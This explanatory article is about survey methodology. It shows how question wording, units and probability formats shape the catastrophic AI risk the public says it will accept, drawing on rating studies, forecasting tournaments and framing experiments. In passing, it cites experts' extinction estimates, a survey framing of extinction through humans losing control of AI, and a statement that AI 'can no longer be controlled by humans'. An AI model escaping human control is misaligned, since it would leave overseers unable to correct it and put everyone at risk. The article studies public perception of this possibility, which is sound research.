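# How Question Wording Changes the Catastrophic Technology Risk the Public Says It Will Accept

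## What a survey about acceptable catastrophe measures

In a survey of acceptable risk, researchers ask people how large a chance of harm they would accept in return for a technology's benefits. The harm can be familiar, such as a car crash, but some researchers now ask about catastrophes, usually involving artificial intelligence (AI), that would kill a large part or all of humanity. Answers vary a great deal with how researchers present the probability, the outcome and the alternatives, and also because questions that sound alike are often about different things.

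The subject became more pressing in September 2026, when people who build AI described its dangers in public. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that no other human activity "poses this level of danger". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade. Their colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that the more senior employees were the more concerned ones, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). Hubinger had future systems in mind. He called the risk from existing models "low", as Dwivedi noted in *AI Could 'Kill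 All Humans'?*

Such figures had appeared before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to the same article, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

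Critics object that nobody agreed to these risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Häggström (2025) similarly complains in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the other eight billion people for permission to risk their lives. Whether a survey can show what those people would say depends on which of six quantities it measures.

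### Six quantities that headlines run together

**Perceived probability** is how likely a person thinks an event is. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans "How likely do you personally think it is that humanity will go extinct" within a century, and the median answer was 5%. Hubinger's 10% is also a perceived probability, as are the answers AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Some very high answers pull the mean up, and a headline writer can honestly use either number.

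Worry is a feeling and has no natural unit. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans "How concerned, if at all, are you" about the possibility of AI ending the human race. People can worry a lot about something they think is unlikely if it would be bad enough. A yes-or-no question can fail to separate worry from perceived likelihood. When the Australian pollster Roy Morgan (2025) asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction" in the next two decades, a quarter of respondents said yes. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could truthfully have said yes, while someone who puts it at 1% could have said no because they consider 1% too small to count.

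**Policy support** is approval of a particular measure. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that asked whether they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Catastrophic risk includes both human extinction and very large disasters with survivors. Most respondents supported the delay, which shows that they prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but not whether they find 0.5% acceptable.

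**Priority** is how a problem ranks against other problems. Coleman and colleagues asked one group of Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 62.7% agreed. Another group ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers also asked for a required likelihood, meaning how probable extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median American answer was 30%. This doesn't mean that people would accept risks below 30%, because they can find a risk unacceptable without making its prevention society's top priority.

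**Elicited tolerance** is the level of risk a person says is acceptable in answer to a particular question. One question in Noetel's survey is whether respondents would accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the largest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström discusses the same 2% but connects it with a different benefit, the hope that AI would save humanity from other dangers. The difference matters because a person's tolerance is always for a risk taken in exchange for a particular benefit.

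Economists can also calculate a tolerable risk without surveying anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high an extinction probability a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on the values the modellers give the planner.

**Consent** is permission given to someone who proposes to impose a risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver, held up at an opening drawbridge, who offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström asks, "Do you give the driver your permission?" The driver stays put if the passenger refuses, but a survey respondent who refuses a 1% risk doesn't stop anyone from imposing it. Consent also has other conditions.

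One person can hold very different positions on all six without contradiction. A nurse might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century but not worry about it. She might favour strict licensing of AI companies, vote based on hospital funding, accept a risk of at most one in a million, and never have had a chance to say so to anyone who builds AI. Part of this combination appears to be common. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, a quarter thought AI extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents this as indifference, but it could as easily be resignation, or doubt that any politician would help.

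The same caution applies to the developers, whose continued work does not show that they find the risk acceptable. Marks, in Nolan's account, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. An employee who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may stay in his job because he believes that quitting would not lower the risk.

### Two kinds of framing

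Even when researchers have settled on one quantity to measure, their wording can change the answers, and different kinds of wording effect should be judged differently. Equivalence framing puts the same facts in different words or numbers, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". A person who accepts a technology under one description and rejects it under the other has made a mistake, though an observer may be unable to tell which answer was wrong. A format effect is a change in answers that comes only from how people write or collect the number, such as "1%" or "1 in 100".

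Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, so respondents are given different facts. Suppose one pollster mentions that AI may cure diseases and another mentions that its makers cannot yet control it. A respondent who says yes to the first and no to the second may have weighed both reasons sensibly or may have let a trivial point sway her, and the change in her answer alone doesn't show which. Noetel's question about a 1% risk, for example, offers a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Fewer people ought to accept the risk if the offer were cheaper software instead.

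Whether two wordings convey the same facts depends partly on how respondents interpret them. Someone who takes "90% survive" to mean "at least 90% survive" has received different information from someone who reads that 10% die, even if the researcher thought the two sentences were equivalent.

Two other terms, dread and probability neglect, describe reactions that probability alone would not explain. In studies where people rate hazards, dread is a group of qualities that tend to be rated alike: a hazard judged uncontrollable is also likely to be judged fatal, catastrophic and involuntary. Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is.

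### Converting between percentages, years and deaths

Much of the confusion about tolerable risk comes from units. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance comes to 80 million.

| Chance over a century | As odds | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Equivalent chance per year |
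|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 800 million | about 1 in 950 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 400 million | about 1 in 1,950 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 80 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 1 in 100 million |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same every year. If *q* is the yearly chance, the chance over a century is 1 − (1 − *q*)^100, which is close to 100 times *q* for small risks. The period a figure covers therefore matters as much as the percentage. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, Coleman and colleagues' figure covers a hundred, and the question to AI researchers set no deadline. A 10% risk that recurred every decade would add up to about 65% over a century, though Hubinger was presumably thinking of one dangerous transition rather than a recurring hazard.

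Häggström warns that a company which accepts a 2% extinction risk for one AI model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its rivals. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half at the 35th release. Someone who tells a pollster that 2% is acceptable may mean 2% in total or 2% for each release, which implies a much higher total risk.

Comparisons with everyday hazards introduce another unit. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, which is one passenger's risk on one trip that the passenger chose to take. An extinction risk of 1 in 30 million would fall on everyone at once and amount to about 270 expected deaths.

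Expected deaths are a limited measure of how bad such a risk is. A one-in-a-million extinction risk has 8,000 expected deaths, but it would actually kill either nobody or everybody. Häggström gives the figure serious weight but declines to rule out a technology on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The figure may also be too low. A disaster certain to kill 80 million people has the same expected deaths as a 1% chance of extinction, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, which would raise the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people who may never exist. Häggström now considers counting them an impractical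 detour, since he thinks the threat to people already alive is reason enough to act.

### What a valid measure would have to do

A survey answer can count as a measurement of tolerance only if it passes certain tests, one of which is that equivalent questions get the same answer. Someone who accepts a 1% risk per century should accept a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year. Experts are not always this consistent. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, machine-learning researchers gave a median 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that this would result from humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. The medians suggest that the wording affected the answers, though they don't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent.

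Answers should also change with the size of the risk. People show scope insensitivity when they give nearly the same answer even though the number of lives or the probability differs greatly. A respondent who rejects both a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk may be scope insensitive, or may sincerely refuse any chance of extinction. Such a refusal is hard to follow in practice because, as Häggström observes, even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A researcher has to ask about several levels of risk and several sizes of disaster to distinguish scope insensitivity from sincere refusal.

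In an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, against 20% for the others. The preliminary question roughly halved the answer without adding any new fact about extinction. The most likely reason is that the comparison made the size of the loss easier to grasp. If so, 9.5% is the better considered figure, but another comparison might halve it again. Preferences behave this way when people form them while answering instead of holding them beforehand.

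The participants then divided limited resources between extinction risks and current problems such as health care and homelessness, on a scale from −3 to +3. The two groups hardly differed, at 0.64 and 0.54, even though the thresholds they had stated were far apart. This result is more troubling for anyone who wants to use such numbers, because the thresholds should have governed how the participants divided the resources.

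A further test is whether survey answers predict real choices. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) review surveys on AI and warn that support for a use of AI does not directly show that a person intends to use it, and that opposition is weak evidence of how the person will act politically. Researchers have done little to check whether the measures in these surveys are valid or reliable. Only 7% of the questions in their database of 189 public opinion studies concern behaviour. For ordinary hazards, researchers can at least compare what people say with how they drive or what they pay for a safer car. No such record of choices exists for human extinction, so researchers have to make the comparison with smaller risks and assume that people treat extinction the same way.

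## Rating studies: why some risks are tolerated less than others

Researchers can study the acceptable risk of familiar hazards without asking anyone. Cars, mines and power stations have killed people for decades, and the accident records might show how much danger a society accepts for a given benefit. Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) is the best-known attempt to use them this way. Starr, an engineer, assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, past death rates would be a guide to what risks people will accept from new technologies.

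Starr estimated the risks and benefits of several activities and plotted them against each other, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary risks. He concluded from the gap between the curves that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

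These famous figures do not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. The curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between them, and Otway and Cohen called any such number "speculative". The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

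Classing driving and flying as involuntary is also odd. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked Americans to rate hazards from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Driving averaged 3.0 and commercial flying 2.9, both on the voluntary side.

Even perfect accident data would not show that people accept a risk in the sense of approving of it. Car travel in the United States grew about sevenfold while disposable incomes grew about fourfold, and Otway and Cohen point out that people may simply have been able to afford more cars. They also note that people act on the risks they perceive, while accident data cover only the actual risks.

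### Asking how much safer things should be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) put the question directly to 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, ranging from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online.

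One group of participants judged risks and another judged benefits. Those judging risks ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safe enough that it could be riskier. Anyone who chose "too risky" filled in a blank: "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". The instructions said that an unacceptably high risk calls for "serious action, such as legislation", so participants who chose "too risky" were also endorsing some kind of regulation.

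The researchers divided each item's perceived risk by this safety factor to get an acceptable level. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and a safety factor of 7.9, which gives an acceptable level of 6.3.

In 1978, participants called the risk too high in half of all judgments and acceptable in 40%. This is a problem for Starr's method, which treats existing risks as ones that society has already found acceptable. Participants also saw little relation between a technology's existing risk and its benefits. The level of risk they considered acceptable did rise with benefit, as Starr had supposed, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

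By 2013 even this weak relationship had gone. Participants now called only 26% of the risks too high, and the link between how risky an item seemed and how much safer they wanted it had shrunk from about 0.7 to about 0.2. They rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average wanted them to be hardly any safer. The 33 people who had judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average. If most of them were content with skiing as it was, which was the usual answer for most items, a few must have entered very large numbers, enough to distort the average in such a small group.

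There is also no sign of a thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks in the same group's published figures. The average acceptable level is about 26 for the ten items rated most voluntary and about 22 for the eight rated most involuntary. This is not a fair test of Starr's number, because these levels depend on perceived risks that ranged only from 17 to 77. Involuntary hazards also tended to be more useful (electric power had the highest benefit score and smoking the lowest), which makes it hard to tell how much extra risk people tolerate because they chose it.

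### How nine scales became two factors

The more lasting part of the 1978 study concerns the qualities of a hazard. Participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. They judged whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, how well those exposed understand the risk, and how well scientists understand it. They also judged whether skill or care can protect a person, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

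The researchers averaged the answers to give each hazard nine scores, then checked which scores rose and fell together across the 30 hazards. In 2013, hazards rated as more dreaded also tended to be rated as more fatal (a correlation of 0.75), less controllable (0.70) and more catastrophic (0.68). Factor analysis is a way of finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for most of these correlations, and of calculating how strongly each scale is tied to each dimension. Two dimensions accounted for about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Researchers call them dread and unknown risk. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, delayed and poorly understood.

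Nuclear power stood out on both. In *Rating the Risks*, a related study of the same 30 items, League members and students ranked it riskiest, while a third group of lay people ranked it eighth and experts much lower. Lay people rated it at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. The experts' risk judgments closely followed estimates of annual deaths, but lay people's did so only moderately. Four measures together predicted the League members' and students' judgments almost perfectly: ratings of dread, ratings of fatality, and the deaths participants expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

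By 2013, nuclear power had become more familiar, ranking only tenth on unknown risk, but it still had the highest ratings for dread, fatality and involuntariness, and the lowest for control. Yet participants wanted it to be only about 2.6 times safer, much the same improvement as they wanted for private flying and less than they wanted for cars. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that a hazard's score on the dread factor strongly predicted how risky it seemed but did not reliably predict how much risk people would accept from it. There is therefore better evidence that dread makes a hazard seem riskier than that it lowers the level of risk people will tolerate.

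### Averages and the choice of scales

Critics of this method object to averaging ratings across people. Each person's ratings of dread and risk may be only loosely related because of quirks and careless errors. Averaging over 75 people removes most of these, so the two sets of averages can match almost perfectly. Fox-Glassman and Weber, citing 1997 work by Marris and colleagues, concede that averages probably exaggerate how consistent any one person is. Their participants also disagreed with one another a good deal. On an index where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, they scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on how much safer each hazard should be, compared with 0.5 in 1978.

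A government can use average ratings to learn which technologies will meet public resistance, because it is comparing technologies. But averages are a poor guide to why a particular person refuses a particular risk.

A factor analysis also depends on which scales go into it. None of the original nine scales measured whether the people who bear a risk also get the benefits, so unfairness could not have appeared in the results. In later studies that included such a scale, an unequal distribution of risks and benefits was part of the dread factor.

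In the replication 35 years later, with a more varied group of people, the order of the 30 perceived risks was nearly the same (a correlation of 0.83) and two similar factors emerged, but the contents of those factors had shifted. Voluntariness had almost no relation to the dread factor in 1978 (a loading of 0.03) but was a substantial part of it in 2013 (0.65). Lack of control shifted in the same direction. The usual description of dread as fear of involuntary and uncontrollable catastrophe fits the later studies better than the first one, though both samples were too small to establish how much had really changed.

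### Is dread a mistake?

A good argument for ignoring dread is that a regulator who spends ten times as much to prevent a dreaded death as to prevent an ordinary one will save fewer lives with the same budget. The extra deaths will be from hazards that people fear less. News coverage may also affect how much people dread a hazard. Between 1978 and 2013, the average ratings of skiing and mountain climbing moved about one and a half points towards "kills large numbers of people at once". Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that publicity about two avalanches, which killed three and five people, may be part of the reason, though they cannot show it.

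Several of the qualities that make up dread are facts about a hazard that a count of annual deaths leaves out, and some of them matter morally. A cyclist can reduce her risk by riding carefully, but someone who lives beside a reactor can do almost nothing about its safety. Whether people took on a risk voluntarily affects whether anyone needed their consent, and whether the people in danger also get the benefits is a question of fairness.

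Some dread comes from beliefs that may be false. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in a given year. If that study was right, these respondents were mistaken about reactors rather than biased in how they valued lives, and better information should have calmed them.

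Rating studies cannot easily separate the reasonable part of dread from the rest, because the qualities they measure tend to occur together. When Fox-Glassman and Weber tried to isolate the effect of each scale on perceived risk, dread and fatality no longer had a detectable effect of their own. Controllable hazards came out as riskier than uncontrollable ones, probably because the list included handguns, smoking and police work. Such estimates are fragile because they rely on nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards.

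Dread is probably best treated as a mixture of concern about control and fairness, which deserves weight, and gut reaction, which needs further support. The case for taking dread seriously is unusually strong for human extinction. Nobody could opt out or escape through skill, and everyone would die, so the most extreme ratings on scales of choice, control and deadliness would be accurate.

### Ratings of AI

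Two recent studies apply parts of this approach to AI, though neither used the nine scales or asked how much safer AI should be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from advanced AI, including job losses, terrorist attacks and human extinction. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more serious than experts did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down. Both groups rated existential harms such as extinction as less likely than economic or ethical harms but higher in impact. The experts may not be typical, since the researchers emailed 8,000 people to recruit these 118.

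The response format limits what can be inferred from the likelihood answers. Participants moved a slider that started at 0% and went up to 100%. An answer of 0% could therefore mean that a participant thought the event was impossible or that they never moved the slider, and the starting point may have pulled other answers down. The slider moved only in whole percentage points, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. The question also gave only a vague period, "the next decade or two".

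*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, rated 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range from −100 to +100. On average, the public scored the risk at 35 and the benefit at −5, while experts scored them at 19 and 15. In experts' overall judgments of AI, benefit counted for about three times as much as risk, compared with twice as much among the public.

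Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64. Across the 30 hazards in the 2013 study, perceived risk and benefit were unrelated. These results do not conflict, because the first compares people and the second compares hazards. They do show that average ratings of hazards can be a misleading guide to how individuals judge risk and benefit.

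The scores for individual statements are stranger.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood (public / experts) | Personal risk (public / experts) | Value if it happens (public / experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −46 / −51 |
| supervises our private life | 56 / 61 | 67 / 65 | −51 / −67 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 / 60 | 36 / −11 | 4 / 50 |

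Members of the public rated the personal risk from AI that supervises their private lives higher than the risk from AI that destroys humanity. They also thought surveillance much more probable, but that does not explain the difference. When asked in the value question to assume that the development had come true, they still judged the destruction of humanity slightly less negative than surveillance.

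Few Germans can really believe that. More likely, some respondents did not take the statement seriously or answered quickly. The median participant finished the survey, which included at least 75 ratings, in under ten minutes. Also, anyone who had already given surveillance the worst score could not rate extinction any lower. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as emotional reactions more than careful weighing. The experts' score of −81 looks more sensible, but each expert rated only 15 statements, so the score comes from only about 25 people.

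### From a rating to a limit

Researchers have long hoped to turn such judgments into a threshold regulators could use. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the methods for finding a "socially acceptable" level of risk and were doubtful. Most ratings have no natural unit, so a risk score of 42 on the German scale does not correspond to any number of deaths, nor a likelihood score of −20 to any percentage.

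The question about how many times safer a technology should be comes closest to elicited tolerance, but it works only if people agree on how dangerous the technology is now. For cars, a researcher can look up the death rate and divide it by the answer. For AI, each respondent starts from their own guess of the current risk. Suppose two people both want AI to be ten times safer. One puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the American survey by Coleman and colleagues, and the other at 0.01%. The first would accept a risk of 0.5% and the second 0.001%, which is 500 times smaller, though they gave the same answer. Someone who refuses any chance of extinction could not answer the question, because dividing a risk by a number, however large, never reduces it to zero.

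## Experiments on how a small probability is written

An answer such as "ten times safer" depends on what people think the present risk is, and their guesses can change by a factor of more than half a million when researchers ask for the number in a different way.

The evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In 2022, FRI ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chances of human extinction and other disasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, who at first answered in percentages.

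The graduates' medians fell between those of the two tournament groups. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he wondered whether there had been any point in asking the specialists. FRI then went back to the graduates with a list of ten events and their odds, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, participants answered by filling in X in "1-in-X".

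| Median estimate | Human extinction by 2100 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1-in-X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' first estimate of the probability of extinction, 5% (1 in 20), was 750,000 times their second. For AI-caused extinction, the ratio was 600,000. With a population of 8 billion, the first estimate of total extinction risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530.

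AI's share of the total risk changed little, from two fifths in the first pair of medians to half in the second. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the result suggests that the graduates had some idea of how AI compared with other threats and very little idea of how large either risk was.

### Format or examples?

The switch from percentages to odds may not explain the whole gap, because FRI introduced the list of examples at the same time. The graduates were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers were wrong.

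A researcher could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by using four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and only one group in each pair would see the list of examples. The list could use percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%. No one appears to have published this experiment. FRI ran a partial test in which it removed the rarest events from the list, and several participants then chose the lowest number that remained. The examples must therefore account for part of the gap, but the test does not show how much the format added.

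Karger suggests that those participants may be very bad at judging small chances, or may be choosing the lowest number offered to show that they think the risk is very low. Answers in percentages have a similar problem. Karger recalls an interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and answered about 15%.

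Reference odds can also raise answers. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

One anecdote proves little, but researchers can test the methods by asking people about rare events with known frequencies and seeing which method gives the most accurate answers. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some methods worked better than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up. FRI does not seem to have published the results. Even if one method clearly did best, there would be some doubt about whether it works for extinction,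 which has no past frequency to check answers against.

### Judging a number that someone else supplies

In most research on probability formats, people see a number and say how large the risk seems, rather than coming up with a number themselves. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, review this work and conclude that a risk generally seems smaller as a percentage ("5%") than as a frequency ("1 in 20 people").

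Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in the UK to test formats for telling people their own chance of dying from the disease. According to Scimex's *Percentages, graphs, personas*, participants found percentages clearest, but percentages made the risk seem lowest. The format "x out of 10,000" made it seem higher. The researchers recommended showing both.

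The format can also change decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. The share who refused was 41% when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The phrase "20 of every 100" probably brought violent people to mind in a way that "20%" did not.

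Percentages made risks feel smaller in these studies, yet the graduates in the FRI study gave much larger risks when they answered in percentages. Both results could hold because the two tasks run in opposite directions. People judging a risk start with a number and end with a feeling about it, while people estimating a risk may start with a feeling, such as "very unlikely", and look for a number to match. If 1% feels tiny and 1 in 100 does not, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage, but choose an X much larger than 100 when asked for a "1 in X" chance.

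That would explain the direction of the FRI gap but not its size, since no effect found in research on judging numbers comes close to a factor of 750,000. The range of answers that each format brings to mind probably matters more. People use percentages mostly for things like exam marks and election forecasts, where 1% is about the lowest figure anyone uses, but they know odds of millions to one from lotteries.

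### Numerators, denominators and words

People can judge the same probability differently when it is written as a different frequency. Denes-Raj and colleagues (1995) found in three experiments that people judge an unlikely event as less likely at 1 in 20 than at 10 in 200. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, because people pay too little attention to the total number the cases come from. It can even lead people to rate the smaller of two risks as the larger. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi reported that people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of every 100.

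Other experiments found the opposite for frequencies that start with 1. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin and colleagues reported that a medical risk of 1 in 200 seemed larger than one of 5 in 1,000. Sirota and colleagues (2014) re-examined this "1-in-X" effect in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* and found it real but weaker than first reported. Perhaps several cases give readers more victims to picture, while a single case makes it easier for them to imagine being the victim. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't predict which effect will be stronger in a new survey.

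A more basic problem with odds in the form "1 in X" is that a larger X means a smaller risk. Schneider and colleagues warn that some readers take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The same confusion could lead people who have to fill in X themselves to write a low number, such as 1 in 10, when they mean a very low risk.

Frequencies also suit medical risks better than extinction risks. A reader can imagine the group described by "1 in 20 people like you will die." A 5% chance of extinction has no such group, because there is only one humanity. A careless reader of "a 1 in 20 chance that AI kills everyone" might picture one person in twenty dying, and would then be judging a disaster that kills about 400 million people rather than extinction.

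Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "unlikely" covers anything from 0% to 33%, so an "unlikely" extinction could have a chance of nearly one in three. Words can affect choices even when people understand them as intended. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 British participants lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some saw the chance of winning as a number and others as a phrase. Those who saw phrases asked for less when the chance was medium or high, even among those who had translated the phrase correctly. They do not report this effect for the 1% ticket, the only one with a chance anywhere near those in debates about extinction.

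### When the probability hardly matters

All these effects depend on people attending to the probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued that people attend to it much less when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, students imagined a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it.

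| Median payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the payment to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that even a small chance of a shock makes people imagine it, and imagining it is about as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%.

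For *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median offer rose from $25 to $100 as the risk rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 at both levels, though the average offer still rose. Sunstein concluded that vivid worst cases can produce public demand for regulation that the size of the risk doesn't justify. He thought governments should first try giving people information, but that if the fear persisted, it might be worth spending money to reduce it, because living in fear is itself a harm.

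The experimental support is mixed. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments with several thousand people. In the original, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. The replication found a very small difference in the opposite direction. This weakens the general theory, although Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment.

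McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) offered a different explanation in *Valuing Money and Things*. A person can price a 1% chance of losing $20 by multiplying. A shock has no dollar value to multiply, so people struggle to work out a price and give a vague answer at any probability, whatever they feel about the outcome. By contrast, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, had people choose between drugs with different possible side effects and found that they attended less to the probabilities than in similar choices about money.

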